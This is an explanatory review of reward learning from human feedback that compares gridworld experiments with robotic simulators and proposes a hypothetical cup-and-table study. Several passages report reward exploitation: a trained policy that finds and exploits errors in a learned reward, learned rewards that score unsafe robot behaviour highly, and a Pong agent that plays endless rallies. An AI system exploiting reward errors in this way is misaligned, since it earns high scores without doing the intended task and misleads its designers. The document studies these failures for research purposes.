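Researchers can respond to doubts about grids by repeating the experiment with a simulated robot. A robotic simulator models a robot's body and the forces acting on it, so the robot moves continuously and can fall over, drop things or bump into them.

### Where the pressure comes from

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues end their grid study on influencing people's answers by calling for similar experiments in robotics, where learning from comparisons is already common. Shaheen and colleagues believe their result on slippery ground will carry over to more complex environments, but warn that physical robots may cause misunderstandings that a grid doesn't capture.

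A peer reviewer has also asked for more than a grid. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) treats a designer's reward as evidence of what the designer really wants, and its tests used small maps of grass, dirt and target squares. In one of the paper's three public reviews, the reviewer called these "simple toy MDPs" and recommended acceptance, but wanted to see the method on a real-world problem with a reward from a human. The other two reviewers didn't ask for a harder domain. One review from 2017 is weak evidence of a general demand, and a robotic simulator with simulated feedback would not have met either part of this reviewer's request.

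### Robot rewards in 2026

Much recent work on rewards for robots starts from large pretrained models, usually of images and text, rather than from one person's feedback. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 methods that use such models to evaluate a robot's behaviour. The model receives a task description, a goal image or a demonstration and estimates, for example, whether the robot has finished or which of two attempts is better. One model can serve many tasks, so designers don't have to write a new reward for each.

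Human judgement still enters these rewards, but often indirectly. Some early methods measure how well the camera image matches a written description of the task, so a person supplies only the description. Others learn from successful demonstrations and treat later frames as closer to completion. Newer models also train on failed attempts and on preferences between attempts. In at least one method, a vision-language model makes the pairwise judgements instead of a person. Anyone applying a gridworld finding about human feedback to such a reward should first check whether people or a model supplied the labels.

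Human judgement also remains a standard for checking the learned reward. Liang and colleagues cite a study on a real robot in which learned rewards gave high scores to unsafe behaviour that human evaluators rejected. In their own test of 27 reward models on 1,117 videos of real robots, the best models ranked complete attempts well enough to select the good ones. But their moment-by-moment scores tracked how far along the attempt was more closely than the state of the task, so a robot that sets a cup down and then knocks it over could keep the credit for placing it. No model signalled when the camera view needed to judge the attempt was missing.

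How much these errors matter depends on how the reward is used. A reward used to pick the best of ten finished attempts only has to rank them correctly. A policy trained on the reward is optimized for high scores, so it can find and exploit errors that never appeared in those ten attempts.

### 700 comparisons on simulated robots

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) is an early example of using human feedback to train simulated robots. The experiments included eight tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with robots such as the four-legged Ant. Contractors read one or two sentences about a task and then compared pairs of one- to two-second clips. They took three to five seconds per comparison on average, so 700 comparisons took at most an hour.

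Three processes ran at the same time: the agent trained on the current estimate of the reward, the software chose new pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour, and neural networks fitted the reward to all the answers so far. The fit assumed partial return and noisy rationality, plus a 10% chance that the person answers at random however clear the difference is. In the earlier grass example with β = 1, this allowance for random answers reduces the factor by which one wrong click shifts the learner's odds from about 49 to about 13.

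For comparison, Christiano and colleagues also generated synthetic labels with a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. With 700 labels, agents performed nearly as well as those trained directly on the true reward. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, depending on the task.

On Ant, human labels did clearly better than synthetic ones. Christiano and colleagues think this was because the instructions asked contractors to prefer clips in which the robot was "standing upright". The true reward also contained a bonus for staying upright, but it helped training less. This suggests that one good instruction to labelers can make a reward easier to learn from. Because the contractors and the program judged by slightly different rewards, the result doesn't show that people judge an assigned reward better than a program that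 knows it.

The evidence on human labels is also weaker than that on synthetic ones. Each human result comes from a single training run, while each synthetic result is an average of five runs. On two of the eight tasks, a researcher gave the feedback instead of a contractor.

Agents that learned from 1,400 synthetic labels did slightly better than agents that trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward gave credit earlier, to behaviour that usually leads to reward later. In the public reviews of *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), one reviewer found this explanation unsatisfying, since the labels contain no information that the true reward lacks. Another suspected that people judge clips by something like value, or how well things will go from there, rather than strictly by reward. That could explain why human labels did well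 in the racing game Enduro, where people rewarded any progress towards passing a car, but not the result with 1,400 labels, which a program produced by comparing only the true reward earned within each clip. On a small grid, an experimenter could settle the question by computing the best policy for the learned reward and for the true one.

Two of the three reviewers also thought the paper added little to earlier methods beyond scale, so a harder domain does not guarantee better reviews.

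In the simulator, Christiano and colleagues taught a one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, in less than an hour. They saw no clear way to write a reward for a backflip, and few grids could include a behavior like that. But without an assigned reward they also had no score, so they could only judge the result by watching the robot.

### Simulators without people

Later studies have tested more kinds of feedback in simulators, but often without human participants. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared six kinds: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions of groups of similar moves, and preferences between such groups. The tests used six MuJoCo robots, a robot arm that sweeps an object into a hole, and three driving tasks. A program generated all the feedback from the true reward and from policies trained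 on that reward.

The two descriptive kinds generally gave the best results. This ranking may be weak evidence about feedback from people, because the program described each group of moves by its average true reward. Few people could supply such a number, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that collecting this feedback from real users would be difficult. The comparisons were also unusually easy, since the program left out pairs with similar rewards. Each data set had 10,000 items, so a person working at the contractors' speed of three to five seconds per comparison would need 8 to 14 hours to produce one set of comparisons.

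A learned reward's correlation with the true reward was a poor predictor of how well an agent trained on it would do. On Ant, the correlation was high but the agents did poorly. On a simulated humanoid, agents came close to expert performance although the correlation was lower. The earlier warning about scoring rewards by their closeness to the true reward therefore applies to trained robots as well as to planning problems.

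*Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) lets the learner choose where to ask for feedback and in what form. The learner groups similar states and asks more questions in the groups where recent answers contradicted its predictions. It then picks a form of feedback by weighing how informative each form has been, how much effort it demands, and how likely the person is to answer. The aim is to avoid side effects such as trampled grass or a broken vase.

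They tested the method in four simulated domains: a city, a room with vases, a box-pushing task and the Atari game Freeway. The city runs on robotics software, but its decision problem is a gridworld. The robot moves in four directions with a penalty of 1 per move, and the state records its position, the surface and whether there is a puddle. The best order of questions differed between domains. Asking for a demonstrated action before asking for corrections helped in box pushing, but the reverse order was better in the vase room.

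No users took part in the experiment. A program answered the questions in the first three domains, and for Freeway the researchers used existing recordings of people's play and eye movements. The method assumes that feedback is immediate and accurate. Anand and Saisubramanian plan user studies and continuous tasks as future work.

| Study | Where the agent acted | Who gave the feedback |
|---|---|---|
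| Christiano and colleagues | Eight simulated robots, seven Atari games | Contractors and researchers, plus a program for comparison |
| Metz and colleagues | Seven robot tasks, three driving tasks | A program |
| Anand and Saisubramanian | City, vase room, box pushing, Freeway | A program, plus human recordings for Freeway |
| Shaheen and colleagues | Twenty grid maps | 211 people |

Moving to a simulator therefore often replaces one simplification with another. A study can't show how people give feedback if a program supplies the answers, however realistic the robot looks.

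### What the experimenter gives up

On a small grid, value iteration finds the best policy. In a simulator, the usual substitute is an agent trained on the assigned reward. This agent may fall short of the best policy, as it evidently did in the Lunar Lander tests. If a random agent has a return of 0, the best policy 100 and the substitute 80, dividing by 80 instead of 100 makes every normalised return 25% too high.

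Assigned rewards are also harder to teach in a robotic simulator. The participants in the delivery study learned a short list of reward values and practised with it. MuJoCo rewards combine distances, positions and speeds, which nobody can add up while watching a two-second clip, so Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors a verbal description instead. When a contractor's answer disagrees with the true reward, the experimenter can't tell whether the contractor made a mistake or interpreted the description differently but reasonably. The experimenter can reduce this problem by using a reward with two or three parts that people can see, such as the length of a path and whether a cup falls.

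Borrowed simulators can contain hidden hints about the task. In the standard versions of several MuJoCo tasks, the episode ends when the robot falls. An agent whose learned reward is positive everywhere would try to stay upright even if it had learned nothing about falling from the feedback. Christiano and colleagues replaced these endings with a penalty, which the agent had to learn about from the labels.

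Each participant costs more in a robotic simulator, mainly because training agents after the session takes longer. Metz and colleagues report that training one agent on a MuJoCo task takes about an hour. Learning a separate reward for each of 200 participants and training five agents on each reward would therefore take about 1,000 hours of training. On a grid, value iteration would solve all 200 rewards in minutes. For the Atari games, Christiano and colleagues put the computing at about $25 and five hours of labelling at about $36, so computing was already a large part of the cost in 2017.

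It is also harder to give every participant the same questions. Christiano and colleagues found that a reward learned only from early clips did badly, because the agent later reached situations nobody had judged. In the game Pong, such an agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played endless rallies. Asking questions throughout training helps, but then each participant sees clips that depend on their earlier answers. Metz and colleagues instead drew a fixed set of clips from agents at different stages of training. Using a fixed set like this would make participants comparable, but it requires agents already trained on the true reward.

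A simulator simplifies the friction and contact that a physical robot would encounter, and participants know that nothing will break. They also see only the camera angle that the experimenter chose, which can hide whether a hand has gripped an object. But the simplification helps in a study of beliefs, because the experimenter sets the chance of a slip and so knows it exactly. With a physical arm, the experimenter would have to measure that chance.

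### Telling a bad reward from bad training

When an agent in a simulator behaves badly, the learned reward may be wrong, or the training algorithm may have failed to find the behaviour that scores highest under that reward. Liang and colleagues make the same point about physical robots, where the control system is a third possible cause.

The first check is to train an agent on the assigned reward with the same algorithm and the same amount of training. If that agent also fails, the experiment can't say much about the learned reward. If it succeeds, the experimenter can score both agents under both rewards, over the same starting positions. Suppose the agent trained on the assigned reward has an assigned return of 80 and the agent trained on the learned reward has 50. The returns under the learned reward then help to locate the fault:

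| Learned return of the agent trained on the assigned reward | Learned return of the agent trained on the learned reward | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | 40 | Training failed, because a policy with a higher learned return exists |
| 30 | 40 | The learned reward is at fault, because it ranks the worse policy higher |

Neither conclusion requires knowing the best policy. In the first case, the learned reward may still have faults. The experimenter should therefore train for longer, or start from the better agent, and then check again.

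A second check is to discard the agent that trained while the reward was being learned and train a new one from scratch on the learned reward. McKinney, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, report that learned rewards can fail this test, on small problems with a table of states and on continuous control tasks. The original agent can look good because the feedback covered the situations it reached, while a new agent explores others. The new agents' performance depended on the design of the reward model and the behaviour in the data. On a grid, planning from scratch is the normal procedure, so the problem shows up without a special test.

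Training results also vary by chance, so each learned reward needs several runs with different random starts. The experimenter should report the spread of the results as well as the average.

### An illustration: a cup near the edge of a table

As a hypothetical example, the slippery-cliff study could be adapted to a simulated arm that slides a full cup across a table to a coaster. A large tray stands in the way, so the cup can pass either in front of it, 3 cm from the edge of the table, or behind it.

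The assigned reward is −1 for every 10 cm, +10 for reaching the coaster and −100 if the cup falls, which ends the attempt. The front route is 60 cm long and the back route 100 cm, so without a fall their returns are 4 and 0. A fall replaces the +10 with −100, a difference of 110, so the back route is better once the chance of a fall exceeds 4/110, or about 3.6%.

| | Slippery-cliff grid | Cup and table |
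|---|---|---|
| Goal, the same for everyone | Reach the cookie, avoid the holes | Reach the coaster, keep the cup on the table |
| Short route | Beside the holes | Between the tray and the edge |
| Belief that the text changes | Elfie slips towards holes | The cup skids off near the edge |
| Measure of belief | Rating from 1 to 5 | Expected falls in 100 trips |
| Feedback | Comparisons, corrections, obstacles | Comparisons and redrawn paths |
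| Learned reward | Not fitted | Fitted and scored by lost return |

Every participant learns the same reward and sees the same table, tray, camera angle and pairs of routes. The software draws each route as a line on a still picture, because a video of the trip would show whether the cup skids.

Half the participants, chosen at random, read that the table is dry and the cup stays where the arm puts it. The other half read that the table is wet and that a cup passing in front of the tray skids off one time in three. In the simulation, the table is dry for both groups.

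*What to measure.* Participants first estimate how many cups in 100 would fall on each route. Unlike a rating from 1 to 5, this estimate can be used directly to calculate expected return. Participants then compare routes and redraw some of them, while the software records how often they choose the back route and how close to the edge they draw their own paths. If people are noisily rational with β = 0.1 and believe the text, 40% of the "dry" group and 96% of the "wet" group should choose the back route.

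The experimenter then fits a reward to each group's answers, using a learner that assumes the table is dry and includes a weight for passing close to the edge. From the "wet" group's answers, the learner would infer an edge penalty of about 37 points, which is really the expected loss from skidding. An arm with that reward takes the back route on the dry table and loses 4 points. On a larger table, it would accept a detour of more than three and a half metres. This step measures how much harm the false belief does, which the grid study did not.

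To check whether the arm's behaviour comes from the learned reward or from training, the experimenter can also divide the table into 5 cm squares and solve this small grid exactly with the same reward. If the grid solution goes in front of the tray but the trained arm goes behind it, the likely cause is the training or the coarse squares, not people's answers.

On the grid, the text shifted feedback by about one standard deviation. The simulator results would contradict the grid finding if the text changed people's estimates of a fall just as strongly but hardly changed their choices. With 100 people in each group and one average score per person, the 95% interval extends about 0.28 standard deviations either side of the estimate. An estimated shift of 0.1 standard deviations would then rule out a true shift half as large as the grid's or larger. That would be good evidence that feedback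 about the arm doesn't follow beliefs the way feedback about Elfie did.

If the text doesn't change people's estimates, the experiment doesn't test the finding. This could easily happen, because everyone has years of experience with cups on tables and may not believe the text. It would still be useful to learn that beliefs are harder to change in a familiar scene. If people's choices shifted but the learned reward led to the same route, that wouldn't contradict the finding, because the belief would have affected the feedback without doing harm on this table.

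The simulator also allows two additions that the grid study avoided or left for later. First, researchers can change beliefs by showing videos of the cup skidding or holding firm on a different table, without any warning text, which participants are more likely to take as an instruction. Second, the "wet" group can watch ten safe trips along the front and then give feedback again. If the cup fell one time in three, ten safe trips in a row would happen less than 2% of the time. People who still choose the back either haven't updated their beliefs or have another reason to avoid the edge, and asking them to estimate the risk again would help to tell these apart.

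### Choosing between a grid and a simulator

A grid is enough when the claim is about logic, such as whether a kind of feedback can identify a reward, or when a single counterexample would refute a general claim. A grid is also better for a first test of how people turn known rewards and beliefs into answers, because such a test needs many participants and an exact score but rarely needs realistic movement. If a method fails on a grid that meets the method's assumptions, moving to a simulator will mostly make the failure harder to explain.

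Researchers need a simulator when what they are studying doesn't exist on a grid, such as errors that people make because of speed or camera angle, rewards that a learner has to find in images, or movements that people can recognise but not specify, like the backflip. They also need one when the training algorithm is part of the claim. For example, testing whether a method can train robots from 700 comparisons requires training robots, and also requires people to make the comparisons if the claim is about human comparisons.

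Running both a grid and a simulator makes sense when a researcher wants to say that a human effect found on a grid matters for robots, or that one method is generally better than another. For example, Hong and colleagues paired their grids with Lunar Lander. The two versions should share the reward, the wording of the questions and, as far as possible, the choice between routes, so that a difference in results has few possible causes. Starting with the grid saves effort, because the researcher can use it to fix the instructions and estimate β, then take only the main comparison to the simulator. A grid can also help after a simulator study. If a simulated robot behaves strangely, a grid with the suspected feature, such as an early ending or a hidden hazard, can show whether that feature is enough to cause the problem.

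For claims about safety around real people and objects, a physical robot has to come next, with human evaluators watching what it does.
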